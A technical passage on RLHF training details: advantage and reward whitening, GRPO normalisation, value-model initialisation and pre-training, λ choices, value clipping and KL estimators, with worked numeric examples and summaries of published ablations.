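TRL's current PPO code, which is based on the 2024 replication, leaves reward whitening off by default, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *PPO Trainer*. The published benchmark command doesn't turn it on. In that benchmark, GPT-4o mini preferred the summaries of a 1-billion-parameter PPO model 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the fine-tuned model. PPO can therefore improve summaries by an outside measure without reward whitening, although the benchmark has no whitened run for comparison.

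In verl, another open library for this kind of training, the function that computes GAE skips masked positions and whitens the advantages but not the token rewards. Someone moving a setup from OpenAI's 2019 program to either library will therefore lose reward whitening unless they add it back. Losing it mainly changes the scale of the value model's targets when every response is 24 tokens long. If responses can end at any point, it also removes an unintended reward or penalty for length.

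## Normalising and clipping advantages

After GAE has turned the token rewards into advantages, most PPO programs rescale the advantages before they update the policy. This step, called advantage normalisation or advantage whitening, subtracts the average advantage $\bar A$ of a batch and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_A$:

$$\tilde A_t=\frac{A_t-\bar A}{\sigma_A}.$$

Normalising advantages to a standard deviation of 1 is meant to keep the size of the update steady when the scale of the reward changes. Only the policy update uses the normalised advantages, so the value model still learns to predict rewards in their original units. As in reward whitening, dividing by the standard deviation does not change the balance between the reward model's score and a KL penalty applied through the token rewards.

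A batch of four tokens is enough to see the side effects. Their mean advantage is 0.30 and their standard deviation is 0.495.

| Raw advantage | Minus the mean | Normalised over the batch | Normalised in two minibatches of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.21 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.61 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.40 | 1 |
| −0.4 | −0.7 | −1.41 | −1 |

The token with a raw advantage of 0.1 turned out slightly better than the value model predicted, but after normalisation its advantage is −0.40 and the update makes it less likely. If all four raw advantages were a hundred times smaller, from 0.009 down to −0.004, the normalised values would be the same. If differences that small are only errors in the value model's predictions, the update pushes the policy towards noise as strongly as it did for the larger advantages.

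Whether the change of sign is a mistake depends on why the mean was 0.30. If the value model's predictions are all 0.30 too low, the token's true advantage is −0.2 and the subtraction corrects it. If the value model is accurate, the average advantage of a large batch is close to zero, and any remainder is sampling noise. This noise is roughly the standard deviation of the advantages divided by the square root of the number of responses, rather than tokens, because tokens from the same response share an outcome and so aren't independent. That is 18% of the standard deviation with 32 responses and 3% with 1,024, so in a large batch the subtraction changes the sign only of advantages that were already close to zero.

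### Minibatch, batch or group

The last column of the table shows how much the normalised values depend on which advantages the code averages over. PPO usually splits a batch into minibatches for the gradient steps, and a program can normalise within each one. In the example, the token with an advantage of 0.6 ends up at −1 because it shares a minibatch with a token that has a higher advantage, while the token with 0.1 ends up at 1. Real minibatches are larger, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The PPO-max experiments used batches of 128 responses and minibatches of 32, and normalised advantages within each minibatch.

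GRPO, which has no value model, normalises within a group of responses to the same prompt. Let $R_i$ be the reward of response $i$, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R},\qquad A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=R_i-\mu_R.$$

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Subtracting the group's mean reward is necessary here because it supplies the baseline, so the debate about group normalisation is only about whether to divide by the standard deviation.

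If one of eight responses to a maths problem is correct, Dr. GRPO gives it an advantage of 0.875 and the others −0.125, while GRPO gives 2.65 and −0.38, about three times as much. If four of the eight are correct, Dr. GRPO gives ±0.5 and GRPO gives ±1, twice as much. GRPO's division by the standard deviation therefore raises the relative weight of problems the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. If all eight responses are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero under both methods.

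### Advantage clipping

Some programs also cut off normalised advantages at a limit $\delta$:

$$\hat A_t=\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{A_t-\bar A}{\sigma_A},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right).$$

Unlike the clip on PPO's probability ratio, this one limits how strongly any one token can pull on the update.

Clipping matters most when extreme advantages are rare. Suppose 99 of 100 responses earn a reward of 1, the last earns 0, and the value model predicts 0.99 for all of them. The raw advantages are 0.01 and −0.99. Normalisation turns them into 0.10 and −9.95, which widens the gap between them from 1 to about 10. Clipping at ±1 then reduces the gap to 1.1, close to its original size.

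### Early results

Andrychowicz and colleagues found no significant improvement from advantage normalisation in conventional reinforcement learning, according to the PPO-max researchers' summary. One possible reason is that Adam already rescales the gradients, so rescaling the advantages as well has little effect.

In the PPO-max experiments, which used a learned reward, tightly clipping normalised advantages stabilised training much as tightly clipping rewards did, but the right limit was harder to find. The researchers therefore advised constraining the rewards instead. Like their other single-trick comparisons, this one was about stability, so it doesn't show which clip gives better responses. In their plain PPO run, the distribution of scores grew a long tail as training went on. Either clip may help by limiting the influence of the few responses in that tail.

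*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reported more favourable results for normalisation. It tested PPO on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons of chatbot responses, and on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. Advantage normalisation stabilised PPO and improved its results, but larger batches helped even more, especially on the programming tasks. With a small batch, plain PPO outperformed the SFT model on HH-RLHF and CodeContest but did much worse than it on APPS. At a batch size of 64, the trained model scored 33.7% on the introductory APPS problems, lower than before training.

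The HH-RLHF result comes closest to a learned-reward setup, whereas a program can check code by running it. The importance of batch size suggests that normalisation may have been compensating for small batches. The size of the advantages in a small batch depends heavily on which prompts were drawn, and dividing by the standard deviation evens out the updates. Larger batches vary less to begin with, so if this explanation is right, normalisation should help less as batches grow.

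RLHF can also work without this step, at least with a different algorithm. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called KLQ on 1-billion-parameter models trained on Reddit summaries and on chatbot dialogues, with a reward model for each. KLQ fits predictions of future reward by regression and has no advantages to whiten. The paper compared it with TRL's PPO, which whitens advantages, a step described in TRL as important. The two methods reached similar rewards, and GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every KL coefficient tested. However, each comparison used only 32 prompts, and KLQ and PPO differ in too many ways for the results to show how much worse PPO would do without whitening. Brown and colleagues thought that an equivalent step might improve KLQ.

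### When the task is nearly solved

The BPCO study argues that batch normalisation is harmful in principle. As a policy approaches the optimum, its advantages should shrink towards zero, and so should its updates. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantages at the same scale even when there is little left to learn.

Qi and colleagues removed normalisation when training on their small set of solvable maths problems. The training reward stayed about as high, and accuracy on AIME 2025, the held-out competition, improved. They attribute the improvement to gentler updates once the policy had nearly fitted the training problems. With normalisation, the range of the advantages also kept widening during training.

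That widening happens because failures become rare, even though normalisation fixes the standard deviation at 1. In the earlier example, a wrong answer's normalised advantage is −9.95 when 99% of answers are correct and −31.6 when 99.9% are, so a single wrong answer can dominate the update.

Normalisation causes a worse problem in batches with no wrong answers. With 1,024 responses per iteration, as in their test, and 99.9% of answers correct, about 36% of batches are like this. Every response in such a batch earns the same reward, so the advantages differ only because the value model's predictions differ. The correct update is close to zero, but normalisation scales these prediction errors up to a standard deviation of 1.

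When unnormalised advantages shrink slowly, Adam enlarges its steps to compensate, so updates may not shrink on their own. Adam can't compensate in the same way for a scaling factor that jumps from one batch to the next. On a nearly solved task, normalisation may therefore do less harm by keeping updates from shrinking in general than by amplifying particular batches whose advantages are only noise.

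Removing normalisation brought only a modest gain on the larger set of 40,300 problems. That fits this account, because training there had probably not converged and the policy still had plenty of wrong answers to learn from. When Qi and colleagues put normalisation back, the advantages again grew during training, though less than on the small set. They still recommend leaving normalisation out by default.

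Their tests with 30-billion-parameter models and with rubric-based rewards can't show how much normalisation matters there, because the baseline normalised advantages and let the value model predict rewards outside the possible range, while BPCO did neither. On one of the two larger models, this baseline stopped improving on AIME 2025 after the first 100 steps, but either difference could be responsible.

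### The case for dividing

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by each group's standard deviation, which they interpret as a way to take larger steps where that is safe.

A simplified version with one parameter per prompt shows the idea. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer and $z$ its log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p),\qquad \frac{d^2p}{dz^2}=p(1-p)(1-2p).$$

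The first expression is the slope that gradient ascent follows. The second is the curvature, the rate at which that slope changes, which determines how far a step can go before the slope is no longer accurate. Both become small when the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, so a plain gradient step is short even though the low curvature would allow a longer one.

The variance of a 0/1 reward is also $p(1-p)$, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation lengthens the step most where the slope is smallest. At $p=0.95$ the slope is 0.0475, about a fifth of the 0.25 at $p=0.5$. After the division, the two are 0.22 and 0.5. The nearly solved prompt still has less influence, but the difference is much smaller.

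Ge and colleagues prove a faster convergence guarantee for GRPO under strong assumptions: one correct answer per question, a simplified policy, exact gradients, and no interference between prompts. The normalised method's bound is the unnormalised one multiplied by

$$C=\frac{5}{2}\times\text{average within-prompt standard deviation}.$$

Normalisation has the better guarantee if $C$ is below 1, which requires an average deviation below 0.4. A prompt with a 20% or 80% success rate has a deviation of 0.4. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the measured $C$ ended at 0.28 for the easier problems and 0.45 for the harder ones. But $C$ was also below 1 early in training, when the methods performed alike, so a better guarantee does not always bring a visible gain.

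They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight responses per prompt and three seeds. All three versions subtracted the group mean and used the learning rate that worked best for the version without division. The final accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Advantages divided by | GSM8K, easier | GSM8K, harder | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation within the prompt's group | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
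| Deviation over the minibatch | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| Nothing | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

Dividing advantages by the standard deviation within each group performed best on every set. Its lead emerged between iterations 100 and 300, when some prompts had become easy for the model and others had not. When prompts have similar success rates, their standard deviations are also similar, so dividing by them is little different from dividing by a constant.

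The benefit of division within groups disappeared for a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems. Late in training, accuracy was 85.9% with division within groups, 85.4% with division over the minibatch and 86.1% with no division, and it varied by about 0.6 points between seeds. But in a single run on harder problems, division within groups scored about 6 points higher than no division on a held-out competition.

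These findings are compatible with BPCO's because the two studies normalise different things. With 0/1 rewards and eight responses, any group with differing rewards has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5. Dividing by it can therefore change the relative weight of two prompts by at most a factor of 1.5, and groups with identical rewards contribute nothing. BPCO's advantages come from a value model and share one standard deviation per batch. When that deviation is very small, dividing by it amplifies the value model's prediction errors, even if the rewards are identical.

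### Graded rewards

The factor of 1.5 holds only because the rewards are 0 or 1. With graded rewards, a group whose responses get similar rewards has a small deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two groups, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by the deviation gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This scales up the second group's advantages ten times as much as the first's, so a near-tie counts as much as the difference between a failed response and an excellent one.

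Their reward combines three scores between 0 and 1. A language model judges the response against a checklist written for the prompt and also rates it as a whole, while small programs check explicit requirements such as length. They used a group-based algorithm related to GRPO, with 16 responses per prompt, and computed advantages as

$$A_i=6\,(R_i-\mu_R).$$

The fixed factor of 6 keeps advantages at about the size that division would give them, except that advantages in a near-tie stay small. The two groups in the example would get advantages of ±3 and ±0.3.

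Weng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the division. The two versions behaved alike at first, but the one without division later improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. They present this as a diagnostic experiment, and it used a weaker judge than their main runs. The result is weak evidence on its own, but the arithmetic behind it doesn't depend on this experiment.

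Weng and colleagues also measured how unreliable small score differences can be. They had the judge score the same 16 responses to each of 100 prompts ten times. The sign of a response's advantage flipped between scorings 18.6% of the time without the checking programs and 11.8% of the time with them. They had selected prompts whose responses differed in how many explicit requirements they met, so the sign could well flip more often in groups of near-ties.

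### When the amplified difference is the reward model's error

A reward model trained on human comparisons also gives graded scores, so near-ties are common. Part of the difference between two scores is model error, which can be large enough to give an advantage the wrong sign. Unlike the judge above, a reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so scoring it again adds no information. Larger batches do not average out a consistent bias, such as higher scores for responses that contain a certain phrase.

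Suppose the true quality of the responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.12, and error accounts for 20% of their variance. Now suppose training makes the responses more alike, so that the standard deviation of true quality falls to 0.1 while the error stays the same. The scores then have a standard deviation of 0.51, and error accounts for 96% of their variance. Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the scores, the error's contribution to them more than doubles, from 0.45 to 0.98.

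Leaving out the division keeps that contribution at 0.5, which is better but still not zero. BPCO argues that advantages should fade, but it assumes a maximum reward that every good response reaches. A reward model usually keeps giving different scores to equally good responses, so those differences continue to drive policy updates.

Division can also protect against a reward model's largest mistakes. Suppose 15 of 16 responses get the same score and the last gets a much higher one because it exploits a flaw in the reward model. Its normalised advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or 3.87, whether its score is 10 points above the rest or 100. Subtracting the mean alone would give an advantage of 9.4 or 94. Dividing within a group therefore enlarges the small errors in a learned reward and caps the effect of large ones, while both effects are limited with 0/1 rewards.

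Scaling advantages by a fixed factor, as Weng and colleagues did, and clipping them would limit extreme values without enlarging near-ties. Setting a minimum for the standard deviation would have much the same effect. The experiments that isolated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation used answer checkers or a language-model judge, so we don't yet know whether either alternative gives better responses with a reward model trained on human comparisons. Testing this would require a judge other than that reward model.

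## Starting and training the value model

Each advantage is measured against the value model's prediction, and rescaling a batch of advantages can't correct systematic errors in those predictions. The value model is least accurate at the start of a run because it has not yet learned from any rewards. Its starting weights determine how large the early errors are, and $\lambda$ determines how much they bias the policy update.

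### Starting weights

The value head is the final linear layer that turns the network's internal state at each token into a prediction. In the 2019 code that Huang and colleagues rebuilt, the head belongs to the policy network and starts at zero, so every first prediction is 0. (The first gradient from the value loss changes only the head, because the signal to the layers below has to pass through the head's zero weights.)

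The value model can also start as a copy of the SFT model with a randomly initialized head, which makes its first predictions arbitrary and different from token to token. Huang and colleagues instead copied the reward model, including its head. They say this can greatly improve the first policy gradients and reduce both drift and the loss of other abilities during training. They cite Noukhovitch and colleagues (2023) for this claim and report no PPO runs that started the value model differently.

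An implementation can pre-train the value model before normal PPO begins, whatever weights the value model starts from. During this stage, the policy stays fixed and generates responses, and only the value model is trained, using the rewards for those responses.

### The first advantages from a copied reward model

When the value model starts as a copy of the reward model, its mostly negative outputs before the EOS token distort the first advantages. For a summary beginning "Been with GF for", Huang and colleagues report an output of −4.87 at the first token and a score of 0.65 at the EOS token.

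These outputs become value predictions after a shift by one position. The output at a token depends on that token and everything before it, so it is the prediction before the *next* token. The tokenizer splits "Been" into "Be" and "en", and the −4.87 at "Be" is the value before "en". The 0.24 at the question mark is the value before the EOS token. The 0.65 at the EOS token is the score and is never used as a prediction, since nothing follows it. The value before "Be" would come from the last token of the prompt, which the example leaves out.

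The table gives the resulting advantages, ignoring KL terms. At $\lambda=0.95$ an advantage depends on every later prediction, so with this example we can calculate advantages only for the last few tokens.

| Token | Output at this token | Value before it, copied head | Advantage, λ = 1, copied head | Advantage, λ = 1, zeroed head | Advantage, λ = 0.95, copied head | Advantage, λ = 0.95, zeroed head |
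|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| en | −4.47 | −4.87 | 5.52 | 0.65 | | |
| with | −5.85 | −4.47 | 5.12 | 0.65 | | |
| GF | −4.99 | −5.85 | 6.50 | 0.65 | | |
| … | | | | | | |
| me | −3.93 | −4.63 | 5.28 | 0.65 | 4.91 | 0.56 |
| alone | −1.83 | −3.93 | 4.58 | 0.65 | 4.44 | 0.59 |
| ? | 0.24 | −1.83 | 2.48 | 0.65 | 2.46 | 0.62 |
| EOS | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

With the copied head, "en" gets an advantage more than thirteen times as large as the EOS token's. The difference arises because the reward model happens to produce low numbers for unfinished text, regardless of how much either token improved the summary. PPO had already trained the policy that wrote this summary, so the scores in the first batch of a run would usually be lower, but the outputs before the EOS token would still be mostly negative.

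Advantage whitening hides the size of this error. If the last four tokens were the whole batch, whitening at $\lambda=0.95$ would turn the copied head's advantages into 1.04, 0.77, −0.33 and −1.48, and the zeroed head's into −1.32, −0.47, 0.42 and 1.36. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, although the raw spread was about fifty times larger with the copied head. A log of only the whitened advantages would not show that the predictions were off by five points. Whitening does not remove the trend along the response, though. The advantages fall with the copied head and rise with the zeroed head, so the two starts push the probabilities of the same tokens in opposite directions.

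In a real batch, the zeroed head does better than these four tokens suggest, because most of the spread comes from differences between responses. At $\lambda=1$, each token's advantage is its response's score, and whitening then subtracts roughly the batch's average score. For the first few iterations, that average serves as the baseline that the value model would otherwise provide.

### How low predictions can shorten responses

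At $\lambda=1$ the copied head's errors add noise but no bias, because $V_t$ shifts the advantage of every possible next token equally. At lower $\lambda$, later predictions enter as well. If only the last token carries a reward $R$, the GAE sum rearranges to

$$A_t=\lambda^{T-t}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V_{t+k}-V_t.$$

The first two terms are a weighted average of the actual reward and the value model's later predictions. Those predictions depend on which token the policy chose, so their errors do not cancel.

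Suppose for simplicity that the value model predicts the same number $v$ everywhere. The formula then reduces to $A_t=\lambda^{T-t}(R-v)$. If $v$ is below any reward the response could earn, every advantage is positive and shrinks with the token's distance from the end. An EOS token comes last, so its advantage is the full $R-v$.

For example, a value model might predict $v=-5$ at every token on a maths problem where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. If the policy stops immediately with a wrong answer, the EOS token's advantage is $-1+5=4$. If it continues for 1,000 more tokens and gets the answer right, the next token's advantage at $\lambda=0.95$ is $0.95^{1000}\times6$, which is practically zero, so the update favours stopping. At $\lambda=1$ the advantages are 4 for stopping and 6 for continuing, so the correct answer gets the larger one.

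Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe a collapse of this kind in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with no KL penalty and $\lambda=0.95$. An answer checker gave rewards of 1 and −1, but they still started the value model from a reward model. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The checker did not reward brevity, so they plotted advantages against token position and found that earlier tokens had higher advantages. They traced this pattern to the reward model's low outputs on unfinished text.

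The same bias exists with a learned reward, but it is weaker when responses are short. With $v=-5$ and 20 tokens to go before a summary that will score 0.65, continuing has an advantage of $0.95^{20}\times5.65$, or about 2.0. Stopping now has an advantage of 2.1 if the truncated summary scores −2.9. PPO would therefore push slightly more towards stopping, even though the truncated summary scores 3.5 points lower. In practice, the value model's predictions rise towards the end of a response, which weakens the bias, and training corrects their errors. Summaries in the 2024 replication grew longer during PPO, so any early push towards stopping did not last.

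### Value pre-training

Yuan and colleagues prevented the collapse by pre-training the value model. They sampled responses from the fixed starting policy and trained the value model on the observed rewards, without using its own predictions in the targets. The loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They think the predictions were moving into the right range during the quick phase, and that the model was learning which tokens make success more likely during the slow phase. After pre-training, the advantages no longer had the same slope along the response, and the responses kept their length.

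The length of value pre-training also mattered. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pre-training, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting in the longest run. They report a single figure for each setting, so the difference between 100 and 150 steps could be noise.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest ablation in *VAPO*, a follow-up that adds five further changes to PPO. They trained a 32-billion-parameter base model and averaged its accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts per problem. The full recipe reached 60%, with peaks of 60% to 61% in three repeated runs. Removing value pre-training had the largest effect of any single change. Without it, the model reached 11% and collapsed in the same way as with ordinary PPO, which reached 5%.

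Zheng and colleagues tested value pre-training with a reward model trained on human comparisons and found a much smaller effect. Starting from their PPO-max program, they compared a value model copied from the reward model with one copied from the SFT model and given a random head. The training curves differed early on but ended up similar. They also tried pre-training the value model first, which made the early phase steadier, and they recommend this in place of a learning-rate warm-up. No outside judge compared the resulting responses, so their quality may have differed even where the curves were similar.

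Response length and $\lambda$ probably account for part of the difference between these results. Reasoning responses run to thousands of tokens, and if they become very short, they lose the reasoning that the model needs to get any reward. The value model can then learn to predict the rewards of short wrong answers accurately without helping the policy to recover. A chat model can still write an acceptable answer when its responses get somewhat shorter. PPO-max also has a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the SFT model's behaviour while the value model is still learning, whereas Yuan and colleagues turned theirs off.

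Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from value pre-training in their small BPCO test. The policy answered each problem about a thousand times over the run, which gives the value model many chances to learn how hard each one is. In their larger experiments, all the methods with a value model pre-trained it for 15 iterations, so those runs don't show whether pre-training helped. In the rubric experiment, they started both networks from the same base model. A base model with a new head hasn't been trained to give unfinished text low scores, so it lacks the error that Yuan and colleagues had to remove.

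Value pre-training should carry over to learned rewards, because it fits the value model to whatever reward the program uses. With a learned reward, it also lets the value model learn the reward model's arbitrary offsets before they affect the policy. Both stages must normalise the scores in the same way, because if the running mean and standard deviation restart when PPO begins, the pre-trained predictions will be in the wrong units.

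Copying the reward model, by contrast, is only possible if the project has one. The copied weights may still help after pre-training, because they encode features that predict the score. This is more plausible when the reward model also supplies the training reward than when an answer checker supplies it, as in the two reasoning studies. Zheng and colleagues' comparison suggests that the SFT model's weights work nearly as well, so a project without a suitable reward model loses little.

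The value model's learning rate affects how quickly it recovers from a poor initialization. This rate was about three times the policy's in the PPO-max experiments, twice in VAPO and ten times in BPCO. *VAPO* justifies the higher rate by the need to keep up with a changing policy. The 2024 replication used the same rate for both networks. It also gave the value loss a smaller weight, but this has little effect if the networks are separate, because Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the loss.

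### Choosing λ for each network

PPO usually uses the same $\lambda$ to compute the advantages and the value model's targets, since each target is the old prediction plus the advantage. Yuan and colleagues argue that the two need different settings of $\lambda$. In games and robotics, $\lambda=0.95$ reduces the noise that builds up over many random rewards, but an RLHF response gets a single score, which is a less noisy target.

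At $\lambda=0.95$ that score also has little effect on the targets for early tokens. Its weight in the target for token $t$ is $0.95^{T-t}$, which is 31% at the first of 24 tokens, 7% at the first of 53 and below 1% at the first of 100. The rest of the target is made up of the value model's own earlier predictions. With the constant prediction of −5 and a final score of 0.65, the first token of a 53-token summary gets a target of about −4.6, so even a perfect fit would correct only 7% of the error in that iteration. At $\lambda=1$ the target is 0.65.

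Their recipe, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), therefore combines value pre-training with $\lambda=1$ for the value targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. Their headline gain on AIME, from 5.6% to 49.0%, appears to compare a baseline limited to 8,000 tokens with a final run allowed 16,000. With the shorter limit for both, accuracy rose from 5.6% to 41.9%. The policy's $\lambda$ made a difference of its own:

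| λ for the policy (value targets at λ = 1) | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

The run they describe as lacking separate settings also scored 29.4%, and matched the last row on a science benchmark too, so it probably used 1 for both networks. It therefore shows the harm from a noisy policy update, not from training the value model at 0.95. *VAPO* tests the latter. Removing the separate settings lowered its accuracy from 60% to 33%, which the paper attributes to the reward fading as it passes back to the early tokens.

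Qi and colleagues found that $\lambda=1$ targets made BPCO's training more stable and faster. They also explain why a common diagnostic had failed to reveal the problem. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the targets $\hat V$ the predictions $V$ account for:

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\text{Var}(\hat V-V)}{\text{Var}(\hat V)}.$$

The value model's explained variance quickly approached 1 with targets at $\lambda=0.99$, while the policy's training remained unstable. These targets contained the value model's own predictions, so the model could match them without predicting the actual outcomes. Explained variance was lower and more informative when measured against the observed reward.

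The argument for $\lambda=1$ targets depends only on the position of the reward, so it also applies to a score from a reward model. Zheng and colleagues also give the value target as the plain sum of later rewards. The best $\lambda$ for the policy is less certain. Errors in the subtracted $V_t$ don't bias the policy update, but when $\lambda<1$ the sum also contains later value predictions, and Qi and colleagues point out that errors in those do bias it. Yuan and colleagues' derivation that an arbitrary value model adds no bias therefore holds only for the subtracted $V_t$. How low $\lambda$ can go depends on how accurate the value model is.

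Experiments with learned rewards offer little guidance on choosing $\lambda$. Zheng and colleagues compared value and advantage estimates at several settings, but not the quality of the resulting responses. They found that $\lambda=0$ reduced variance but was numerically less stable, while $\lambda=1$ was noisier. They used 0.9 elsewhere, following earlier practice.

### Adjusting λ to the length of the response

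A fixed $\lambda$ looks ahead by roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens, or 20 tokens at 0.95, however long the response is. *VAPO* makes this distance a fixed share $\alpha$ of the response's length $L$ instead:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

VAPO uses $\alpha=0.05$, and removing this adjustment lowered its accuracy from 60% to 45%. BPCO uses the same formula with $\alpha=0.4$. In its small test, a fixed $\lambda=0.99$ raised the training reward fastest, but accuracy on held-out problems peaked early and then fell. With $\lambda=1$, accuracy didn't fall, but learning was slower. The adjusted $\lambda$ gave faster learning than $\lambda=1$ and a smaller fall in accuracy than $\lambda=0.99$.

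The two values of $\alpha$ have very different effects on short responses.

| Response length | λ at α = 0.05 (VAPO) | λ at α = 0.4 (BPCO) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 tokens | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 53 tokens | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.98 | 0.9975 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.998 | 0.99975 |

VAPO's setting makes $\lambda$ lower than 0.95 for any response under 400 tokens, and negative below 20 tokens. Copying it into a summarisation program would make the advantages depend far more on the value model, whereas in long reasoning it makes them depend less on it. BPCO's setting gives the usual 0.95 at 53 tokens. It also keeps the weight of the final reward in the first token's advantage near 8% at every length, since $(1-1/(\alpha L))^L\approx e^{-1/\alpha}$. With VAPO's $\alpha$ that weight is about two in a billion, so the earliest tokens' advantages depend almost entirely on the value model, which pre-training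 and $\lambda=1$ targets have made more reliable.

The formula does not depend on where the reward comes from, so it can be used with a reward model as long as $\alpha$ suits the response lengths. It matters most for chat data, where one batch may contain answers of 50 and 1,500 tokens. No experiment has tested it with a learned reward and an outside judge.

### Limits on the value predictions

PPO programs often clip the value loss in much the same way as the probability ratio. If $V_t^{\text{old}}$ is the prediction from the start of the iteration, the loss is

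$$\max\Big[(V_t-V_t^{\text{target}})^2,\;\big(\text{clip}(V_t,\,V_t^{\text{old}}-\varepsilon_V,\,V_t^{\text{old}}+\varepsilon_V)-V_t^{\text{target}}\big)^2\Big].$$

Once a prediction has moved more than $\varepsilon_V$ towards its target, the second term is larger and constant, so that token stops contributing to the gradient. The 2024 replication used $\varepsilon_V=0.2$.

The value clip's limit of 0.2 is in units of reward, unlike the clip on the ratio. If answers score 0 or 1, it is a fifth of the range. In the summary above, the value before "en" has to rise from −4.87 to about 0.65, which would take 28 iterations at 0.2 each. The clip does not strictly limit the change, because gradients from other tokens can move a prediction further, but it can still cancel much of the benefit of $\lambda=1$ targets when the value model starts badly. If reward whitening has enlarged the scores to ten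 or more, a limit of 0.2 is even more restrictive.

There is little evidence that value clipping helps. Engstrom and colleagues tested four tricks in robot experiments, and value clipping was the only one that the best results did not depend on. PPO-max includes it even though it conflicts with changes to the advantages. With a reward model, a sensible clipping limit would have to scale with the spread of the scores, and pre-training the value model should come first.

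BPCO limits the predictions themselves. An average of rewards between 0 and 1 must also lie between 0 and 1, but an ordinary linear head can output any number. Qi and colleagues pass the head's output $z$ through an arctangent:

$$V=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\Big(\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan z\Big).$$

The bound maps an output of 0 to the middle of the range and keeps even very large outputs inside it. In the small test at $\lambda=0.99$, the linear head made predictions outside the possible range and training was unstable. With the bound, the training reward approached 1. Removing the bound in the larger maths experiment slowed learning and reduced accuracy on held-out problems.

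The bound doesn't carry over directly to a reward model, whose range is unknown. Measuring the range beforehand isn't safe, because PPO searches for responses that score higher than those in the data. On validation data, scores from the 6.9-billion-parameter reward models in the 2024 replication ran from about −3 to 12 on average. If the policy's scores exceeded the assumed maximum, the value model could no longer predict its rewards, and even ordinary responses would get positive advantages. The range is known if the program clips or squashes the scores.

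Even if the score is squashed to between 0 and 1, a KL penalty inside the token rewards can push the value model's target below 0, because the target is the score minus the remaining penalties. In the two 1-billion-parameter runs that over-optimised in the 2024 replication, the KL reached about 50 and 85. At $\beta=0.05$, the penalties total 2.5 and 4.3 points, so the target would be well below 0. The bound would hold if the program applied the penalty outside the reward.

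BPCO can also give the value model information that the policy doesn't see, such as the reference answer to a maths problem. This raised explained variance and sped up learning, but on the small set, accuracy on held-out problems began to fall sooner. In the rubric experiment, showing the value model the grading rubric raised explained variance but did not improve the reward. Human comparisons don't provide a reference answer. The closest equivalent is the reward model's weights, which determine the score and which the value model has if it starts as a copy of the reward model. Predicting the score better also helps PPO raise it, even where the reward model is wrong, so the responses still need to be judged independently of the reward model, however high the explained variance.

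## The KL penalty: how it is estimated and where it enters

The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model. The exact KL divergence between two language models is an average over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute, so RLHF code estimates it from the responses it has sampled.

Implementations also differ in where they put the KL estimate. OpenAI's 2019 code subtracts it from the token rewards. GRPO adds it to the loss, where it is differentiated. An estimator that works well in one of these places can have no effect or do harm in the other.

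### Three estimators of one number

John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, described three estimators in a blog post, and practitioners call them k1, k2 and k3. For a token sampled from the policy $\pi$, let $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Then

$$k_1=-\log w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\log w.$$

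The log-probability difference in PPO's usual token reward is k1.

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the reference model gives them 0.2 and 0.8.

| Estimator | If the policy samples the first token | If it samples the second | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.405 | −0.134 | 0.028 |
| k2 | 0.082 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| k3 | 0.072 | 0.009 | 0.028 |

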